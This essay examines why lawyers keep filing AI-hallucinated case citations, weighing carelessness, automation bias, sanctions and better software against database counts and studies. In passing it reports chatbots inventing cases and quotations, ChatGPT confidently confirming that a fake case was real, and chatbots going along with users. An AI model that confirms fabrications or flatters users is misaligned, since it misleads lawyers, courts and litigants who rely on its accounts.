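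Some of the lawyers whose excuses 404 Media collected describe checking less because of AI. The reporters started from Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions on hallucinated material and pulled the records of dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized. One lawyer in Washington, D.C., had used Westlaw for twenty years before switching to the AI product in Lexis. "I have never had a problem or issue using this tool," the lawyer wrote, and admitted ignoring the product's warning to double-check. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw product that she mistook for the ordinary database. She couldn't show the court the search history because the colleague who had produced the citations was by then suspended from practice.

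Other explanations are more about time. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief and gave it to a paralegal. A team in Michigan was assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when its internet connection failed, and it said it had slipped in its usual verification. Most often, though, the lawyers blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals was handling one for free. He or she hired a freelance paralegal to help write the brief and never looked at the authorities in it.

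These are still excuses written for a judge, but the Washington and Louisiana accounts are at least consistent with automation bias. The Florida lawyer's account describes ordinary trust in a person.

Patrice and practitioners who share his view rely on observation for the claim about lawyers' attention. On a panel in Law Practice Today's *AI Hallucinations in Court The Sullivan & Cromwell Lesson*, Steve Embry, Jennifer Ellis and Michael Eisenberg blamed ignored policies, time pressure and overreliance on AI. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could plant the same false citations in one draft, give it to two groups of lawyers, tell one group that an associate wrote it and the other that AI did, and count the errors each group finds. A second experiment could compare lawyers who built the brief step by step with lawyers who saw only the finished draft. The research on pilots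 makes the effect plausible for lawyers but doesn't establish its size. A pilot has to keep watch for hours in case something goes wrong, whereas a lawyer can look up each citation on a short list.

The first of Patrice's two possibilities, that lawyers never checked everything, may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics lawyer in Memphis, once worked for a man who pulled every case from the library to check his associates' work. Pera admits in ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* that he sometimes leaves cases unread, but adds that "it's my responsibility if I don't" check them. A lawyer with that habit could switch from associates' drafts to AI drafts, check as much as before, and start filing fake cases.

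### An associate's draft and a chatbot's

Pera's habit is reasonable with associates because the supervising partner knows their record and can ask where a case came from and what its facts were. An associate who made the case up would struggle to answer and would probably lose the job. A chatbot can't be disciplined or fired, and when Schwartz questioned ChatGPT about *Varghese*, it confidently confirmed that the case was real.

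AI also makes different errors from those people make. A tired associate gets a page number wrong or reads a case too generously, but very rarely writes several pages of a fake judicial opinion. People seldom make errors as strange as the paralegal's in *Gutierrez*. Steptoe notes that AI tools can make mistakes no human would, so a partner's sense of where juniors go wrong is a poor guide to where a chatbot will.

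An associate can also tell a partner that the argument won't work, while chatbots tend to go along with the user. A speaker named Hawkins called this "the sycophant problem" at a legal technology conference covered by the ABA Journal (2026).

All this assumes that the partner knows when a draft was written with AI. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told the ABA Journal that a lawyer generally can't tell from reading a brief. In *Smith v. Farwell*, a 2024 Massachusetts case, a lawyer filed fake cases that he said came from an associate and two recent law graduates. He knew little about AI and had trusted their work in the usual way, without knowing that AI was involved. The judge accepted that he was sorry and fined him $2,000.

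Partners can also leave junior lawyers out of the work altogether. In late July 2025, Patrice, Rubino and Williams (2025) discussed the firm Butler Snow, which was defending Alabama's prison system against a suit by an inmate stabbed about twenty times. A partner had used ChatGPT to find extra authority and put fake citations into the firm's papers. The judge cleared the associates and removed the partners responsible from the case. Patrice concluded that senior lawyers were treating AI as "a replacement for young humans".

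Usually a junior lawyer drafts and a senior one reviews, so at least two people see each citation. When a partner drafts with a chatbot, any mistake is the partner's, and fewer people are in a position to correct it. One of the Butler Snow partners said the law in this area was so settled that he didn't really look at it. That is ordinary bad lawyering, but in the old workflow an associate would probably have had to find the case, and would have discovered that it didn't exist.

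### When nobody catches the fake

Patrice's warning of July 2025 fits the rival view better than his own. He said on the podcast that opposing lawyers and judges had caught the fakes until then, so the stories mostly just made people roll their eyes. He feared that a fake would eventually get past everyone. It would probably happen in a small case, such as a landlord-tenant dispute, where one side had no lawyer to check the citations and the judge thought the answer was obvious. The tenant could lose because of an invented case and never learn that it was fake.

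*Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia divorce, came close. Lawyers often attach a proposed order to a motion, and a busy judge may just sign and date it. The trial judge did that with the husband's proposed order, which cited fake cases. After the wife's lawyer objected, the husband's side filed an appeal brief with eleven more fake cases, by Patrice and colleagues' account. The appeals court stopped it, but the wife needed a lawyer and an appeal to get that far.

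Kathryn Rubino, the podcast's third host, expected judges to start having their clerks print out every cited case, or to buy software that would do it for them. Patrice agreed this might happen where a lot of money was at stake, but doubted a judge would go to the trouble for "a random divorce in Georgia".

A few weeks later, a federal judge withdrew an opinion after lawyers in the case reported that they could not find many of its citations. Nobody had yet publicly mentioned AI, but Patrice had little doubt that it was the cause. Judges had been the "fire break", he said, and now one had issued the false material himself.

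Patrice's original argument covers part of this. The husband's lawyer did what Schwartz had done, and judges also have a duty to read what they sign. But courts can tolerate some bad lawyering because several people look at each filing. If the lawyer, the opponent and the judge each independently miss one fake in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three. If each misses three in ten, 27 in a thousand get through, or 90 if there is no opposing lawyer. A modest loss of care at every stage therefore does more damage than one lazy lawyer. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, and in June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers.

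Punishing the lawyer afterward also doesn't help a tenant who lost and never learned why. The tenant wasn't lazy and had no duty to check the law the landlord cited. For people like this tenant, how often the software produces fake citations matters more than who is to blame for them.

### Patrice's view since May 2026

In June, Patrice (2026) observed in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* that no amount of public shaming seemed to stop lawyers from citing fake cases. The article is mainly about *U.S. v. Smith*, a Michigan criminal case in which the government supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview. In the transcript, the defendant says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard a question: "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The difference mattered because courts require suspects to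 ask for a lawyer unambiguously. Berg caught the error by checking the source, as Patrice wants lawyers to do. Patrice suggested that an independent court reporter review such transcripts so that a person would check them earlier in the process.

He went further in August, in Above the Law's *Agentic AI And The QWERTY Problem*. "Work product that arrives looking finished blunts the review," he wrote, adding that no one wants to admit it. In October he had only raised this as a question. He had also called truly agentic AI "miserably inaccurate" then, but by August he expected its work to be at least good enough. The problem, he thought, was that the human brain wasn't improving at the same rate.

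Part of Patrice's argument was that if each step of a task is 95% reliable and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten without an error is about 60%. Real workflows can do worse because an early mistake feeds into later steps, and he cited research showing that models become less accurate once they are building on their own errors. Vendors offer a log of every step as a safeguard. He asked how closely a lawyer would check the work by reading a 12-step log at midnight, compared with dropping by a colleague's office for twenty minutes at each stage of a four-day project.

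He also revised the theory behind his October article, where he had suggested that a lawyer thinks an argument through by writing the brief, so automating the writing might remove some of the thinking. In August he said that the slogan "writing is thinking" is mistaken, since partners have always let first-year lawyers write first drafts. He now wanted to protect the thinking that happens during editing. He wrote that a 30-minute edit of an AI draft is not the same as four lawyers reading a brief a combined 30 times over a week.

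Patrice still holds lawyers responsible for checking their work, and still thinks that refusing to use AI would be a disservice to clients. But he now wants firms to slow the process down so that people can keep up. His demands therefore concern how firms organize work as well as the character of the lawyer who signs. In 2023 he looked forward to AI turning five or six billable hours of research into one. He now wants lawyers to put some of those hours back, and he expects clients and firm managers to resist.

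## What happened as the cases multiplied

Patrice's call for slower work is recent. For much of 2025, he wanted judges to punish lawyers more severely, so that others would be afraid to skip checking their citations. Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In a post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

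If carelessness causes fake citations, publicity and penalties should reduce them. Patrice himself had predicted many more cases, and the lawyers would be just as responsible if these deterrents failed. But that failure would suggest that laziness isn't the only cause, since lazy people usually respond to consequences.

### The case for harsher sanctions

In a July 2025 episode of his podcast with colleagues, Patrice said the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* had seemed very small, but that people were only just learning about the technology at the time. He thought lawyers no longer had that excuse.

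He had argued this most fully in May, about *Lacey v. State Farm*, where nine of 27 citations were wrong. A lawyer at one of the two firms had used several AI tools to write an outline, and lawyers at the other firm used it in the brief without checking it. The firms then filed a revised brief that still had about half a dozen AI errors, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), kept by the legal data company Vaquill AI. Wilner, the special master, struck the briefs and refused the discovery order the firms sought. He also made them pay $31,100, with $26,100 covering his own fees and $5,000 going toward the defense's costs. He did not sanction any individual lawyer.

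Wilner thought deterrence didn't require the firms to pay all of the defense's costs of responding. Patrice disagreed in Above the Law. One of the firms was among the fifty biggest in the country, and he asked how many people had handled the brief without checking it. He conceded that humiliation had probably taught these two firms their lesson, but he wanted sanctions to "put the fear back into practitioners" everywhere else. A $31,100 bill, shared with another firm, is unlikely to frighten a firm with more than a thousand lawyers.

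Later that month, in *Am Law 200 Firm Slapped With Order To Show Cause*, Patrice (2025) again asked whether courts were punishing too lightly. He had large firms in mind, which can afford training and have plenty of people to review a filing.

Patrice wanted leniency for lawyers who own up quickly. Above the Law's *Lawyer Cites AI Hallucinations, Responds With Pretentious Meditation On Nature Of Being* (2025) mocks a New York lawyer for invoking the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal in his apology, but recommends the apology's substance as a template. The lawyer had apologized at once and explained what went wrong. He had done his research with an AI product from Casetext, but after Thomson Reuters bought the company, he dropped his subscription as too expensive and could no longer recheck his cases there. A bigger fine would not have solved that problem, although he could still have looked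 the cases up elsewhere.

### From negligence to recklessness

A negligent lawyer should have known about a risk, while a reckless one knew and went ahead anyway. By July 2025, Patrice thought publicity about fake citations was moving lawyers who didn't check theirs from negligence toward recklessness. The distinction matters because a federal court can punish misconduct under its inherent power, without relying on Rule 11, but generally only if the conduct amounts to bad faith, which can include extreme recklessness.

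Judge Anna Manasco used this reasoning on July 23, 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama prison case. Butler Snow's lawyers had filed two motions with a total of five problematic citations. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, so Manasco relied on her inherent power. She found that Reeves, the partner who had inserted ChatGPT's citations, had verified none of them. Courts had warned lawyers about fake citations, and his firm and colleagues had warned him specifically. She called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme" and treated it as equivalent to bad faith.

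Manasco reached the same conclusion about two senior colleagues. Cranford could have exposed the fakes with very little effort. Lunsford, who led the team, first asked to be excused from explaining himself, then told her that the team routinely reused research from earlier cases. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the associates or the firm.

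Manasco imposed no fine because she thought a fine and a reprimand would not be enough. If fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." Patrice, who had been complaining that courts wouldn't impose sanctions "with teeth", quoted the passage in Above the Law's *Court Kicks Lawyers Off Case After Finding Fake AI Cases In Filings*. Real cases supported the points for which the lawyers had cited fake ones, but Manasco refused to go easier on them for that. She considered it luck, and thought leniency would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

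Her point about deterrence is weaker than it sounds, because every case she could cite involved someone whom the earlier penalties had not deterred. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started checking every citation would not appear in any court decision, so the cases don't show how many lawyers the fines deterred.

The recklessness argument is most convincing when the lawyer has received a specific warning. In a Louisiana case in 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven more bad quotations and fined him $1,000. Edwards wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse" (quoted in AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

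The argument is less convincing for lawyers who haven't received any warning. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 90% were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. Most American law practices are small, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. But unlike Reeves, a solo lawyer has no firm policy and no colleagues to repeat the warning. Pfefferkorn concluded that some lawyers never read the stories about fake citations and then become the subject of one. Penalties can't deter lawyers who haven't heard of them, though a judge may still decide that those lawyers should have known.

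### Bigger penalties, but not more of them

Some courts got tougher. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, ordered them to pay the other side's fees, and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, two lawyers owed a total of $110,204.38, most of it for their opponents' fees.

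These cases are unusual. Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded Charlotin's data on October 12 and found a dollar figure for 158 American decisions involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*.

Penalties also seem to have become less common per case. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives figures from the same database. In 2025, 97 of 524 American decisions (about 19%) included a monetary sanction, compared with 58 of 668 (about 9%) in 2026 up to July 27. Referrals for professional discipline fell from 59 to 21. These figures don't support Langham's description of a continuing crackdown, but they include people without lawyers, whom a judge can't refer to a bar, and some of the 2026 cases may still end in sanctions.

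Judges also disagree about whether to sanction similar conduct. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer made sloppy citation errors. Judge Hamilton wanted to sanction the lawyer, but the majority only issued a reminder to "exercise care and diligence". Courts have therefore imposed the larger penalties Patrice wanted in a few cases without making a penalty more likely, though a lawyer tempted to skip checking citations has to worry about both the size of a penalty and its likelihood.

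Punishment may work better on the lawyers who receive it. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, although one appeared in four within 30 days. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado defamation case, a judge sanctioned the lead defense lawyer in July 2025 and again in May 2026, noting that he had already been punished for "this exact type of error".

### What the database counts

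Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025 and added earlier decisions going back to April 2023. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Because the database lists decisions rather than filings, a fake citation leads to an entry only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision.

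*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The count for 2026 was 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. This looks like a clear change of direction from June, when AFP reported that hallucinations in court filings were up eightfold on the previous twelve months.

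The fall between the first and third quarters is about 19%, but it will probably shrink as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database had 2,184 cases on October 10, and he added 150 over the next six weeks or so. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. By comparison, the drop from the second quarter to the third is only 59 cases. The fourth-quarter figure is the least complete, because the quarter had more than five weeks left and recent decisions take time to find.

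The barrister Matthew Lee's separate list of British cases also grew quickly in the autumn. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), published on September 3, lists 76 confirmed or suspected cases, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) shows that the total reached 100 on October 28.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If AI use tripled while fake citations doubled, the rate of fake citations per AI-assisted filing would have fallen even as the count rose. So the steep rise in 2025 doesn't prove that deterrence failed. The number of known cases is also small compared with the courts' workload. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that 633,000 civil cases were pending in the federal courts in 2025. Charlotin told Robert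 that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", though he can count only the fakes that someone caught.

### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the American cases involve self-represented litigants, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 entries (59%) in Vaquill AI's October count. Patrice's argument about lawyers' competence doesn't apply to them. They can't lose a license, many have no access to Westlaw or LexisNexis, and some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

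For American lawyers alone, the same count includes 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Langham's count for 2026 was 256 on July 27. Charlotin therefore added about 105 cases in the eleven weeks between the two counts, or between nine and ten a week, compared with fewer than nine a week earlier in the year. Some of the added cases were probably older decisions, so lawyers may have begun to improve, but the totals up to October don't show it.

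The self-represented cases also allow a rough test of whether penalties deter lawyers. Fines, suspensions and humiliating articles in the legal press are aimed mainly at lawyers, so if they worked well, lawyers' share of the cases should fall. That share was 40% in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Langham's figures. AI use may have grown at different rates in the two groups, which would skew the comparison. Still, the small change is more consistent with a cause that affects both groups, such as the software they use.

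### Better software or better checking

Charlotin mostly credits improved AI models and tools for the fall. He told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". Patrice said almost the opposite in 2025, that they are "not a technology problem".

The best test of the models only partly supports him. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the volume reference belonged to different cases. The rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. It rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

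If errors are independent, a brief with fifteen citations from the best GPT-4o model has about a 17% chance of containing at least one fake. With GPT-5.1 the chance is about 64%. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

The timing also fits Charlotin's explanation poorly. The biggest improvement came by mid-2024, just before the number of court cases rose sharply, though the growth in people using AI could easily have outweighed that improvement. The study ended with a model released before the 2026 decline, so it can't show whether the models people used in 2026 were better.

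The tools built around the models may matter more. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) credits database lookups, retrieval and self-correction with making invented cases less frequent. In retrieval, the software searches a collection of real documents and gives the model what it finds before the model answers. This is close to the safeguard Patrice expected legal technology companies to add in 2023.

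AI legal research products are not reliable enough to use unchecked. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a test in which commercial products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, published an account of that research, which counted both wrong answers and answers whose sources were real but did not support them. The researchers tested the products in 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. The rates also can't be compared with those for ChatGPT's citations, which measure something narrower.

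In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a court-appointed lawyer drafted two briefs with CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI product. Every case he cited was real, but three quotations were invented and he misstated what two of the cases had held. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal and warned that the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." In October another federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

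Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named the AI tool used. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. The higher count for ChatGPT doesn't show that it is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool.

### Subtler errors

The November Texas Lawyer report that Robert cites for the decline also suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. *Farris* fits that description, as does a ruling Brinsa describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. In that case, a lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and "corrected" them by removing the quotation marks, leaving his inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay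 $2,500 personally.

If misdescribed cases are becoming more common, the real decline may be smaller than it appears. They are harder to spot than invented cases, so more of the errors will go unnoticed and never lead to a decision that Charlotin can count.

The shift would also have more than one possible explanation. Better research tools would remove invented cases but leave some misreadings, and so would lawyers who started confirming that each case exists but still didn't read it. Checking software could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5 look for them. The agent caught every nonexistent case but was much worse at finding wrong page numbers. It found 84% of the planted errors overall, but its scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer would still have to open the cases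 to tell which warnings were right.

Deterrence could have contributed by leading lawyers to buy better tools or run these checks, but the quarterly totals can't distinguish that effect from improvements in the software itself.

### Errors before ChatGPT

Patrice compares fake AI citations with ordinary bad lawyering, but Liu and colleagues say invented cases were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. They did find a federal court in Puerto Rico discussing a made-up citation in 2009.

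Smaller mistakes were more common. While testing their checking agent, the same researchers came across more than ten human slips in appellate briefs written before 2022. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276, and another misquoted a court's "jurisdiction of" as "jurisdiction over". The test wasn't designed to find such slips, so they don't give an error rate. They are mostly harmless, since a reader could still work out which case the lawyer meant.

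Misdescribed cases would make a better comparison, but the evidence on them is only anecdotal. Forrest, a former federal judge quoted in Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, said that some lawyers have long failed to read their cases thoroughly. That supports Patrice's claim that the carelessness is old. But without a count from before 2023, nobody can tell how many of the misdescribed cases judges now find come from AI and how many are the kind lawyers always filed but judges seldom looked for.
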